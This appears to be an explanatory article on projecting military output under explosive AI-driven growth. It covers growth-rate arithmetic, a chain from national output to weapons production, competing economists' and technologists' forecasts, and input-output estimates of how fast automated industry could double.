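# Projections of military output under explosive AI-driven growth

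## What these projections claim and the arithmetic behind them

Projections of military output under explosive AI-driven growth are estimates of how many weapons a state could build if advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raised its economic growth far above today's rates. They rely on compound growth. An economy growing 30 percent a year is about 14 times larger after ten years, and if weapons production keeps pace, so is yearly weapons output. A state that builds 1,000 missiles a year now would build nearly 14,000 a year a decade later. A rival that also starts at 1,000 but grows at 3 percent would build about 1,340.

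The world economy has grown by roughly 3 percent a year since 1900. Tom Davidson, in a 2021 summary of his research for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, used "explosive growth" to mean ten times that rate, or 30 percent a year. His colleague Ajeya Cotra defined "transformative AI" by growth of about 20–30 percent a year.

In these projections, AI leads to such rates by replacing human labour. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, and argues that a system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Full automation means that AI and robots can do all the mental and physical work that production needs. This includes mining, construction, machining and assembly, but not work such as babysitting, which does not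 affect how fast factories can multiply. Workers are the one input that today's factories cannot make. If production no longer needs them, robots and factories can make more robots and factories, so physical production grows very fast. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) calls this process the industrial explosion. It requires a set of factories that can collectively reproduce the whole set, with each making parts for other machines, but no single robot has to copy itself.

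### Who makes the projections

The researchers involved are a small group who have helped with each other's work. Damon Binder works at Coefficient Giving, and Davidson now writes for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), grew out of a project that Holden Karnofsky started, and Davidson commented on it. Forethought credits Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting one of its two methods for estimating how fast robots could multiply. Carl Shulman, who discusses the subject at length in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (Wiblin and Harris 2024), reviewed a draft of Davidson's 2021 report. Because of these connections, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the AI Futures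 Project, a forecasting group, have also written about AI-driven industrial growth and its military consequences.

These projections were made for different reasons. Open Philanthropy studied the size and timing of AI's economic effect to help decide how much priority to give risks from advanced AI relative to its other causes. Forethought is more interested in the balance of power, because a fast industrial explosion could quickly give the nation that leads in AI and robotics a decisive economic and military advantage. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether a country could gain that advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Binder worries about domestic as well as international politics, since a government that needs neither taxpayers nor soldiers has less reason to answer to its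 citizens.

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly, and he calls his essay speculative and tentative. Forethought describes *The Industrial Explosion* as a rough research note.

### Growth rates and doubling times

An economy that grows at a constant yearly rate g is (1 + g)^t times its original size after t years. Setting that expression equal to 2 and taking natural logarithms gives the doubling time, the number of years the economy takes to double:

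doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

| Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | 1.34 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1,024 |

The last column rises much faster than the first. Raising the growth rate from 20 to 30 percent more than doubles the size of the economy after ten years. A yearly doubling, which is close to Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy, makes it more than an order of magnitude larger still. A projection of weapons output therefore depends heavily on a growth rate that nobody has observed in a large modern economy over a decade.

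Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate approximates the doubling time well at 3 percent growth but underestimates it at much higher rates. At 30 percent it gives 2.3 years instead of 2.6, and at 100 percent it gives 0.7 years instead of 1.

The way authors quote growth rates can also mislead readers. Binder's technical series gives continuous growth rates, written "per year", for which the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the rate. A continuous rate of 0.69 per year means a doubling every year, or 100 percent annual growth. A reader who mistook it for 69 percent annual growth would calculate a doubling time of 1.3 years. Conversely, 30 percent annual growth is a continuous rate of 0.26 per year.

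All these figures are based on a constant g. Some of the researchers expect g to rise as technology improves, so that each doubling takes less time than the last (superexponential growth). Binder expects growth to start slowly while industry retools.

### From national output to weapons

A larger economy does not by itself yield more weapons. Every projection that goes from growth to arms follows the same chain, whether or not its author writes it down:

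weapons per year = national output × military share × share spent on equipment × conversion efficiency ÷ unit cost

National output is what the economy produces in a year. The military share is the fraction of that output the state spends on its armed forces. The share spent on equipment is the part of the military budget that goes to weapons rather than pay, pensions, fuel, training and upkeep. Conversion efficiency is the fraction of equipment spending that ends up as finished, usable weapons, after the losses and delays of converting general industrial capacity to arms production. Unit cost is the cost of the resources needed to make one weapon.

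A hypothetical example shows how the terms combine. An economy of \$1 trillion spends 3 percent of its output, or \$30 billion, on the military. A quarter of that, \$7.5 billion, buys equipment. At a conversion efficiency of 80 percent, \$6 billion becomes usable weapons, and at \$1 million each the state gets 6,000 a year. If the economy grows 30 percent a year for ten years and the other terms stay the same, the state then gets about 83,000 weapons a year. At 20 percent growth, it gets about 37,000. These figures are annual production, and the size of the arsenal has to be calculated separately.

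To say "if weapons production keeps pace" is therefore to assume that four other terms stay constant or that their changes cancel out.

An error in one of these terms matters far more if it grows every year than if it stays constant. Suppose a forecaster assumes that conversion efficiency is twice its true value, and the true value doesn't change. Weapons output is then half the forecast in every year, and at 30 percent growth the state reaches any given level of production 2.6 years late, which is one doubling time. In an economy that doubles yearly, the delay is one year. Fast growth makes constant errors like this look small, which may be part of why writers on the subject spend so little time on them. If conversion efficiency instead fell by a tenth each year because the arms plants could not absorb the extra orders, weapons output would grow by 17 percent a year rather than 30 (1.3 ×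 0.9 = 1.17). After ten years it would be 4.8 times its starting level instead of 13.8 times.

Binder's essay estimates the growth of physical output and then concludes that a state with an automated economy could build more weapons of every type than its rivals, including shells and drones. He gives no military share or unit cost. The inference is reasonable if the rival's economy is many times smaller, because no plausible difference in military share or unit cost could close the gap. It is much less secure if one economy is only two or three times the size of the other, since the smaller state could make up the difference by spending a larger share on arms.

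The terms also affect one another. Binder expects an automated state to need no defence workers and ever fewer soldiers, which would reduce spending on pay and could raise the share spent on equipment. But a larger military share slows the growth the projection starts from. His yearly doubling assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes. If it reinvests only half, each doubling takes 20 months. Shells, unlike machine tools, cannot help make more of their kind, so a state that wants the largest arsenal in ten years might build few weapons for the first several years.

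The chain includes the number of weapons but not their quality, which part of the argument for dominance depends on. The description of Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* links having twice a rival's GDP to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The 30 years presumably reflects how long modern economies have taken to double. To account for quality, the chain would need another term for the effectiveness of each weapon.

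### GDP and physical output

The first term, national output, is usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the finished goods and services a country produces in a year. The 20–30 percent figures refer to the worldwide equivalent, gross world product. Davidson describes this as the total amount of stuff the world makes, weighted by value. It includes haircuts and doctors' appointments as well as food and clothes. It can double because people make twice as many things, or because they make the same number of things and each is worth twice as much. Only the first kind of growth directly increases the number of weapons a country can build.

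His definition of explosive growth also allows sectors to grow at different speeds, so long as the total grows ten times faster than it does today. An economy could meet the 30 percent threshold mainly through better software and medicine while its steel mills and machine shops expanded at half that rate. Heavy industry could also grow much faster than the total. Machinery makes up 1.1 percent of current US output in Binder's data. If machinery production rose tenfold and nothing else changed, total output at today's prices would rise by only about 10 percent, but the country could equip far more arms factories.

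Falling prices widen the gap. *On not feeling the AGI* quotes the economist Ben Jones, who argued in a review of Davidson's report that spectacular automation can have only a modest effect on GDP. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine, yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of GDP to a couple of percent because corn became so cheap. The argument has less force against a projection of weapons output, where quantity matters, because a fall in the price of shells doesn't reduce the number an army gets. But it is a good reason not to infer weapons output directly from a GDP forecast.

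Correcting GDP for inflation does not remove the difficulty, because measured growth still depends on which prices are used. In Epoch AI's interview *Economics of AI*, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell says that real GDP "is not a quantity". If an economy produces \$50 worth of haircuts and \$50 worth of machines, automation might multiply the number of machines by 100 and cut their price to a hundredth, while haircuts stay as they were. The same physical change then counts as about fiftyfold growth at the old prices, from \$100 to \$5,050, but only about a doubling at the new prices, from \$50.50 to \$100.

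For this reason Binder projects physical output rather than GDP. He argues that an industrial explosion would upend the prices that any conversion to GDP relies on, and that military power depends on how much a country builds, whatever its dollar price. He works from input–output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other. The entries are in dollars, so his method still uses prices, but he considers the tables detailed enough to track the underlying tons of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity.

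The dollar weights matter less in the long run. At the maximum steady rate that Binder calculates, every industry grows at the same pace, so total output grows at that pace whatever prices are used to add it up. Before the economy settles into that pattern, industries grow at different rates, and the growth rate of total output depends on the weights. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that machinery and metals could double within months while electricity and other utilities take years. Binder picks energy production as the best single proxy for the size of the whole economy.

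The choice between current and constant prices also affects unit cost, the last term in the chain. Suppose automation lets a country make ten times as many goods of every kind, including weapons, and each good costs a tenth as much. In current prices, national output is unchanged and the unit cost of a weapon falls to a tenth, so the country can buy ten times as many weapons. In constant prices, output rises tenfold and the unit cost stays the same, which gives the same result. A forecaster who combined the tenfold rise in constant-price output with the fall in current-price unit cost would count the same improvement twice and predict a hundredfold increase.

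## Choosing a growth rate

The 20–30 percent growth figure began as part of the definition of transformative AI that Cotra used to estimate when such AI might arrive. She put the chance at about 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether economics ruled those estimates out, as it would if economists had good grounds to expect 3 percent growth until 2100. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain".

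Cotra and Davidson used 20 or 30 percent to mark the point at which growth would break with modern experience. Neither derived this range from how fast factories can expand. A forecaster who treats it as the most likely growth rate after AGI claims more than they did.

The historical record is mixed on whether such a break could happen. US income per person has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years and shows no sign of speeding up. World growth, however, has accelerated over the past 10,000 years. It took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. Davidson trusts the recent trend more for the near future, because its data are better, and gives the long trend more weight over longer periods. A projection of weapons output over the next ten years should therefore assume slow growth unless there is reason to think the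 drivers of growth are about to change.

### Why automation could raise growth so much

For most of history, a country could turn extra output into more workers as well as more machines. Higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Around 1880, people in the richest countries began having fewer children as output rose. This ended the feedback loop, because labour became the one major input that those countries could not increase by producing more.

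A standard production function shows what this costs. Let output Y depend on technology A, labour L and capital K:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

If a country doubles its machines but has the same number of workers, output rises by only 23 percent (2^0.3 = 1.23). Each further doubling adds another 23 percent but also doubles the maintenance the machines need, so investment alone cannot keep growth going. If AI systems and robots can do the workers' jobs, factories can produce labor (L) as well as machines. Doubling both inputs doubles output, and the extra output can be invested in the next doubling.

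This is enough for fast growth at a steady rate with no new technology. If AI also does research, A rises too and growth becomes superexponential.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, used this production function to work out how cheap a digital worker would have to be. In their model an economy invests a share s of its output, and an AI system that does one worker's job costs c dollars. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

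c ≤ s^(10/7) × \$150,000

They took an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and calculated that this much computing cost about \$15,000 per worker at the time. The condition then holds if the economy saves at least 20 percent of its output, as Western countries have done in the past.

The model's growth rate is very sensitive to c, the cost of a digital worker. Growth is proportional to the savings rate and inversely proportional to the 0.7 power of c. If a digital worker cost \$150,000 instead of \$15,000 and the savings rate stayed the same, growth would be about 6 percent instead of 30. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a plausible range of four orders of magnitude for its estimate of the brain's computation. The \$15,000 figure also excludes the cost of robot bodies.

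Erdil and Besiroglu also argued from increasing returns. Using a published estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, they calculated that growth would accelerate as long as doubling all capital, including AI workers, raised output by more than about 60 percent. Separately, they argued that even partial automation could produce a short surge in growth if it happened quickly enough.

They also weighed nine counterarguments. Regulators might hold AI back, though they would need lasting global coordination to do so for long. Land, energy and other inputs that accumulate slowly might become bottlenecks. Customers might prefer goods made by people, developers might fail to make AI systems behave as intended, and automation might come slowly. The two researchers judged that none of these counterarguments was decisive and that many were not quantified. They put the odds of widespread automation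 followed by explosive growth by 2100 at "about even", and warned against high confidence in that estimate. By their account, Davidson had given 30 percent, assuming sufficiently advanced AI arrived.

Their definition of explosive growth limits how far a military forecaster can use those odds. It requires only one year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 30 percent, while a ten-year projection at 30 percent assumes ten such years in a row.

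### Forecasts in use in 2026

Current forecasts of annual growth range from under 2 percent to 100 percent. At the low end, *AI's phony war?* reports that the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve project US growth of under 2 percent a year for the next decade, while Goldman Sachs projects just over 2 percent. Economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise US productivity by a total of 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts this with economist Anton Korinek's scenarios, in which growth reaches 18 percent a year.

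Acemoglu's figure depends on the inputs to his formula. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares his 2024 paper with one released the same year by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula with different inputs and reached a very different answer. Binder objects that a Nobel laureate's widely cited analysis, evidently Acemoglu's, essentially freezes AI at its 2023 abilities for a decade. That is a good reason not to use the figure for the 2030s, when AI will be able to do much more than it could in 2023.

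The high forecasts come mostly from people who work in AI. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collect three of them:

- Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told *The New York Times* in February 2026 that AI could push growth to something like 10–15 percent a year.
- Aschenbrenner wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the decade ahead could bring growth of 30 percent a year and beyond. He was describing a world in which AGI leads on to superintelligence.
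- Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised readers in a 2026 post on X to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

Moll and Imas read Douglas's remark as a forecast of 100 percent growth a year. His words also fit much slower growth, since two doublings in a decade require only 15 percent growth a year and three require 23 percent. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both say what "could" happen, and none of the three statements, as quoted, includes a probability.

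Anthropic's own economists are more cautious. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model the US economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions:

| Scenario | Share of all tasks AI affects by 2030 | Productivity gain on those tasks | GDP growth in the year to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 35% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | 57% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 30% | over 100% | 15.4% |

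The scenarios are not presented as predictions and have no probabilities assigned to them. The growth figures are continuous rates, so the extreme case is 16.6 percent compounded annually.

Only the extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth, which comes from AI doing about half of today's cognitive work. The model leaves out advances in robotics. This is a serious gap for a projection of weapons output, because growth from cognitive work need not raise production in steel mills and shipyards.

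The model in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* gives higher growth from a similar amount of automation. Its simulated growth can pass 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, but passing 30 percent a year requires automating roughly 50–70 percent of tasks. In both models, growth can reach double digits before full automation, but reaching Davidson's threshold takes far more automation than reaching Amodei's range.

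### The economists' case against double digits

Moll and Imas agree with the optimists that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way and that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits. They point out that a textbook model gives explosive growth once capital replaces labour. But they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and suggest 4–5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though they don't call it a forecast.

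They recommend thinking first about the future size of the economy. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows 4.7 percent a year, and one that grows tenfold in that time grows 16.6 percent a year. At 30 percent a year, it would be 51 times as large after 15 years. Few people would guess 51 if asked how much richer they expected to be by then. This helps catch careless use of percentages, but it can't determine which growth rate is right, since nobody has experience of an economy that can manufacture its own workers.

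Their main argument is that double-digit growth needs five assumptions to hold together.

**Fast automation across the whole economy.** A technology can work for years before most firms use it well. Moll and Imas argue that AI is unlike a million new workers dropped into the economy. But Binder argues that AGI would spread much as skilled labourers do when they arrive in a country, and that generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. Both could be right about different systems, because firms have to reorganise their work around a tool that does parts of many jobs but could hand a whole job to an AGI.

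**Continued spending on what AI automates.** If AI makes some goods very cheap, people may spend more of their income on things it cannot make. Moll and Imas list messy jobs, "relational" goods whose value depends on the person providing them, and scarce physical inputs. Economists call the slow parts of production weak links. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the growth economist Chad Jones, who points out that today's desktop computers are roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times as productive. US growth stayed at about 2 percent over that period.

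If an economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and people must still do a fraction h of the work, automating everything else can raise output by a factor of at most 1/h. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes an economy that produces only essays and buildings, in which writing a hundred times faster may only double total output. The formula gives the same doubling if construction takes half the work (h = 1/2).

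Binder answers the weak-links argument with the same arithmetic. If people must still do one task in 20, he says, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. The two sides agree on the formula but disagree about h. Suppose the whole gain arrives over 15 years. If h is one half, output doubles, growing 4.7 percent a year, which is close to Moll and Imas's baseline. If h is one twentieth, output grows 22 percent a year, which is within Cotra's range.

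The right value of h also depends on what is being produced. Childcare and hospitality count towards GDP but do not slow a missile factory, so h is probably smaller for weapons than for the economy as a whole. Messy jobs and scarce physical inputs could slow both weapons production and the wider economy. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) argues that AI might double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, but that total output would rise by only 20 percent because these sectors make up about 20 percent of the US economy. Spread over ten years, that is less than 2 percent a year for the whole economy, but manufacturing would still double even on these sceptical figures.

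Jones and Christopher Tonetti have built weak links into a full growth model. Their paper puts output only 4 percent higher by 2040, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent by that year. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by then, mainly on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones thinks.

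**Demand and investment.** *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* cites the writer Martin Ford, who warned that workers who lose their jobs to machines are also the customers for what the machines make. Losing these customers is a problem for consumer goods but matters less for weapons, because the government buys them and can tax the machines' owners to pay for them. Private investment in building the factories could still fall short.

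**No AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value.** Cyberattacks would have to do very large damage to stop explosive growth. If they wiped out 5 percent of output every year, an economy that would otherwise grow 30 percent would still grow 23.5 percent. The same attacks would matter far more to an economy growing at 5 percent. A rival might also aim its attacks at the few plants that make essential weapon parts.

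Anthropic's model supports the sceptics who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth in technology by automating research. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.61 percent by 2030, because research still needs physical work. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, since their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

Of these five assumptions, the first two matter most for military projections. Neither Erdil and Besiroglu's 30 percent growth nor Binder's yearly doubling requires technological progress once AI can replace workers.

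### Where the two sides disagree

Binder argued in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which appeared before Moll and Imas's essay, that anyone who predicts slow growth is implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. He added, "That may be right, but it is a claim about technology rather than economics."

This is only partly true of Moll and Imas. They say they expect automation to remain incomplete for 10–15 years, but partly because firms adopt technology slowly, customers shift their spending, and investors may hold back. These are economic obstacles rather than limits on what AI can do. Binder's calculation cannot show that full automation will come soon, and he does not claim that it can. He writes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's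 analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

Moll and Imas therefore disagree with Binder mainly about timing. Moll and Imas's argument does not cover the economy of 2080 or 2100, and Binder considers a few years of slow diffusion negligible compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. They could both be right if AGI arrived in 2045. Moll and Imas are also concerned with GDP, while Binder is concerned with physical output. Their views on what happens to the economy once machines can replace labour everywhere are surprisingly close.

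More argument may not bring technologists and economists together. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two camps stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that the disagreement may come from their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. Davidson noticed something similar in an earlier survey of experts on long-run growth. All of them thought it 90 percent likely that growth per person would average under 5 percent until 2100, but the survey showed them only twentieth-century growth rates and did not mention advanced AI.

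### How far automation has come

The premise of full automation is far from being met in late 2026, especially for physical work. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affects tasks making up about 14 percent of work in the US, and that people use it about one in ten times those tasks come up. Multiplying the two gives about 1.4 percent of all work, compared with 30 percent in their extreme scenario for 2030. They call the 14 percent conservative, partly because the data are from late 2025. That share is 22 percent in cognitive occupations and 1 percent in all others.

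Averages like these hide rapid change in a few areas. Researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, according to Binder, and AI systems have begun to produce original proofs of long-open problems in mathematics. He still considers current systems "not close to AGI", and his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

Robots lag further behind. The best systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but robots lack the competence to do most factory and construction jobs. Binder expects AGI to supply that competence. Price is no longer the main obstacle, since the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about \$13,500 and Tesla is reportedly aiming for \$20,000 for a full-sized one.

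### Which rate to use

The right growth rate depends on how much of the economy's work a projection assumes AI can do:

| What AI can do | Growth per year | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Many tasks, but much of the economy still needs people | 4–5% | 1.5–1.6 |
| About half of cognitive work, little physical work | 10–15% | 2.6–4.0 |
| Most cognitive and physical work | 20–30% | 6.2–13.8 |

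The choice of rate for each set of conditions is a judgement based on the forecasts above. For a projection that ends in 2030, the growth rates of 2.4 and 5.4 percent in Anthropic's two milder scenarios are sensible central cases, with 15 percent as an extreme case. For the 2030s, Moll and Imas's 4–5 percent is a reasonable baseline, and 20 and 30 percent are also useful to a planner who wants to know how large a rival's lead could get. Yearly doubling suits only projections of physical output after full automation, once industry has retooled.

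The 20–30 percent rates should apply from the date when AI can do most of the work, not from today. If a state's output grows 4.5 percent a year for ten years and then 30 percent a year for five, it ends up 5.8 times larger. Applying 30 percent to all 15 years would make it 51 times larger. An error about the date of automation can therefore change the projection more than the choice between 20 and 30 percent.

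A projection should also state how likely its growth scenario is, separately from what happens if the scenario comes true. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a public bet that gives a rough idea of such a probability. Three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked \$60,000 against \$240,000 from Moll and one other person. The three win if US real GDP per person grows at least 15 percent in any single year by the end of 2033. The bet breaks even at a probability of 20 percent, so if each side judged it only by expected winnings, the three think the probability is higher and their opponents think it is lower. This inference is rough because an extra dollar may be worth less to the three in a world that has just become much richer.

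Folding the probability into the growth rate hides how far apart the possible outcomes are, which a planner needs to know. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a rival's output grows 30 percent a year for ten years, and an 80 percent chance that it grows 4.5 percent a year. On average, the rival's economy ends up four times its starting size, the same as with steady growth of 15 percent a year. But its actual size would be either about 14 times or about one and a half times where it started. A defence plan for a fourfold increase would be far too small in the first case and wasteful in the second.

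## Estimating how fast automated industry could double

Growth models usually treat all machines and buildings as a single quantity called capital. A weapons projection needs more detail, because arms production depends on steel mills, power stations and machine shops, and each of these takes a different amount of equipment to build. Once robots do all the work, industry can grow only as fast as such plants can produce copies of themselves. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates from input–output tables that doubling them takes about a year.

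### A two-industry example

Binder combines two older ideas. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input–output analysis in the 1930s to study how industries depend on one another. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate what is now called the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

A toy economy with two industries, machines and energy, shows how to find this rate. The numbers are purely illustrative:

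- A machine in a workshop builds one new machine a year and uses 2 units of energy to do it.
- A machine in a power plant generates 4 units of energy a year.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Suppose the economy has 150 machines, with 100 in workshops and 50 in power plants. The workshops build 100 machines a year and need 200 units of energy, which is exactly what the power plants generate. Fifteen machines wear out each year, so the stock grows by 85. Dividing 85 by 150 gives a continuous growth rate of 0.567 per year and a doubling time of about 15 months.

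Any other split produces fewer machines. With 120 machines in workshops and 30 in power plants, there is only enough energy for 60 new machines a year, and half the workshops stand idle. With 75 in each, the workshops build 75 machines and half the energy goes to waste. An economy that starts with the wrong mix of industries has to change it before it can grow at the maximum rate, which is one reason for the delay at the start of an industrial explosion.

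There is a shortcut. Building one machine a year ties up one machine in a workshop and half a machine in a power plant, or 1.5 in total. The growth rate g is therefore

g = 1/1.5 − 0.1 = 0.567

With hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping becomes a matrix equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry. A gives how much of each good an industry uses up per unit of output, such as the 2 units of energy per machine. B gives how much equipment the industry must have in place, and D gives how much of that equipment it must replace each year. No output goes to consumers in this equation. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result in matrix algebra, guarantees a single highest growth rate and a single mix of industries that can sustain it.

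### The calculation for the United States

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this equation to the 2017 US tables, which cover about 400 industries. The other two matrices come from government data on equipment, buildings and how fast they wear out. Binder adds the public roads, water systems and power utilities that industry relies on, which brings the total capital stock to about \$34 trillion.

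Binder then adds two industries to replace the workers. One makes robot bodies at \$30,000 each. A robot works almost around the clock, so it does the work of about four people. No large humanoid-robot industry exists to measure, so he assumes that robot makers would buy a blend of what makers of machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment buy. The other industry runs data centres, which house the AI that controls the robots and the AI that replaces office workers. A server with eight AI chips costs about \$425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, and replaces about 130 workers. Binder revised the robot and data-centre figures in May 2026, which moderately lowered the growth rates.

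The results depend on how many hours a week the plants run. Each cell gives the continuous growth rate per year, with the doubling time in brackets:

| How hard plants run | Free labour | Robots and computing at expected cost | Robots and computing at ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.33 (25 months) |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 (11 months) | 0.72 (12 months) | 0.42 (20 months) |
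| Emergency | 0.85 (10 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.46 (18 months) |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 (6 months) | 1.26 (7 months) | 0.69 (12 months) |

The "emergency" category in a Census Bureau survey means working day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, with stops for maintenance. Binder expects a robot economy to run between this level and every hour of the week.

At the expected cost, paying for robots and computing barely slows growth, because the two industries together make up only about 2 percent of output. Binder's table shows that a tenfold increase in that cost would lengthen the doubling time from 15 months to 25 at current plant hours. After five years, the economy would be about 5 times its starting size instead of 16. This contradicts the claim in his essay that even a tenfold increase would not change the growth rate significantly.

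An automated economy could grow this fast mainly because it could reinvest so much of its output. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. At the maximum growth rate, construction would make up about 20 percent of output instead of 5 percent, and machinery 17 percent instead of 1 percent.

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and got similar results. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data have problems, the rates run from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France. The US figure is 0.54. At these rates, French industry would grow four times as much as German industry over five years, but differences this large may come more from how countries compile their statistics than from their factories. Binder found no reliable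 data for China, but he expects its rate to be somewhat higher because its industry uses more labour and less equipment.

### What slows the doubling down

**Construction time.** In the toy economy, suppose every new machine waits six months for delivery and installation. The machines that start work today then come from a smaller economy, the one that existed six months ago. The growth rate has to satisfy

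g = (1/1.5) × e^(−0.5g) − 0.1

which gives 0.436 instead of 0.567. The doubling time rises from 15 months to 19. Delays cost more in a fast-growing economy, since idle equipment could otherwise have been making more equipment.

Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. The average wait between using materials and finishing the factory is about half the construction time, because builders use the materials gradually. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a wait of one year for buildings and three months for equipment cuts the emergency growth rate from 0.79 to 0.57 per year. Doubling both waits lowers it to 0.46, at which industry would still double every 18 months.

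**Metals.** Copper is the bulk metal most likely to constrain growth. Average ore grades have fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent, and nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines would require about as much again. In an economy ten times today's size, ore grades would be about 0.15 percent. Below roughly 0.1 percent, the copper is dispersed in ordinary rock, and extracting it may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, and iron, which industry needs in far larger amounts, is plentiful. Binder estimates that declining ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings. However, his estimates for individual metals only go up to a tenfold increase in the economy, which would take less than four years if it doubled every year.

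**Oil.** The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that about 500 billion went into making today's buildings and machines. Doubling the world economy would take 700–1,000 billion barrels, including fuel for transport and other uses during construction. A fivefold economy would need 2,500–3,500 billion, more than is left. The rate of extraction would become a problem sooner, because the world pumps about 36 billion barrels a year, and using 700 billion in one year would require about 19 times that. Binder's estimate is probably too high, because it seems to include oil that went into equipment since scrapped. Even so, a world economy doubling every year would have to start moving away from oil almost immediately.

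A state growing alone could expand further before resources ran short. If it held a quarter of the world's capital, quadrupling its economy would add capital equal to only three-quarters of the world's present total. By Binder's figures, this would use between a third and a half of the remaining oil, most of which is in other countries.

Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times larger, and coal much longer, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder therefore models an economy that runs entirely on electricity. At projected 2030 costs, the growth rate is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. The solar figure is optimistic because factories that run day and night would need more than four hours of storage. Solar panels without batteries allow a rate of 0.68, but this ignores the hours of darkness.

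**Consumption.** Binder's 20-month doubling time is for an economy that reinvests half its output. To estimate how much a society would choose to reinvest, he uses the Ramsey model, in which a planner weighs consumption now against greater consumption later. The choice depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists measure with η. If the planner cares almost as much about the future as the present, the share reinvested is about 1/η. Published estimates of η range from about 1 to 2, so the planner would reinvest between about half and all of output. Competing states might reinvest more. If two equal economies could each grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 per year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half, the other would be more than twice as large after two years.

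The table compares these effects at emergency plant hours, with robots and computing at their expected cost:

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No delays, everything reinvested | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Declining metal ores | 0.77 | 11 months |
| Oil and gas extraction needs five times the equipment | 0.58 | 14 months |
| One-year wait for buildings, three months for equipment | 0.57 | 15 months |
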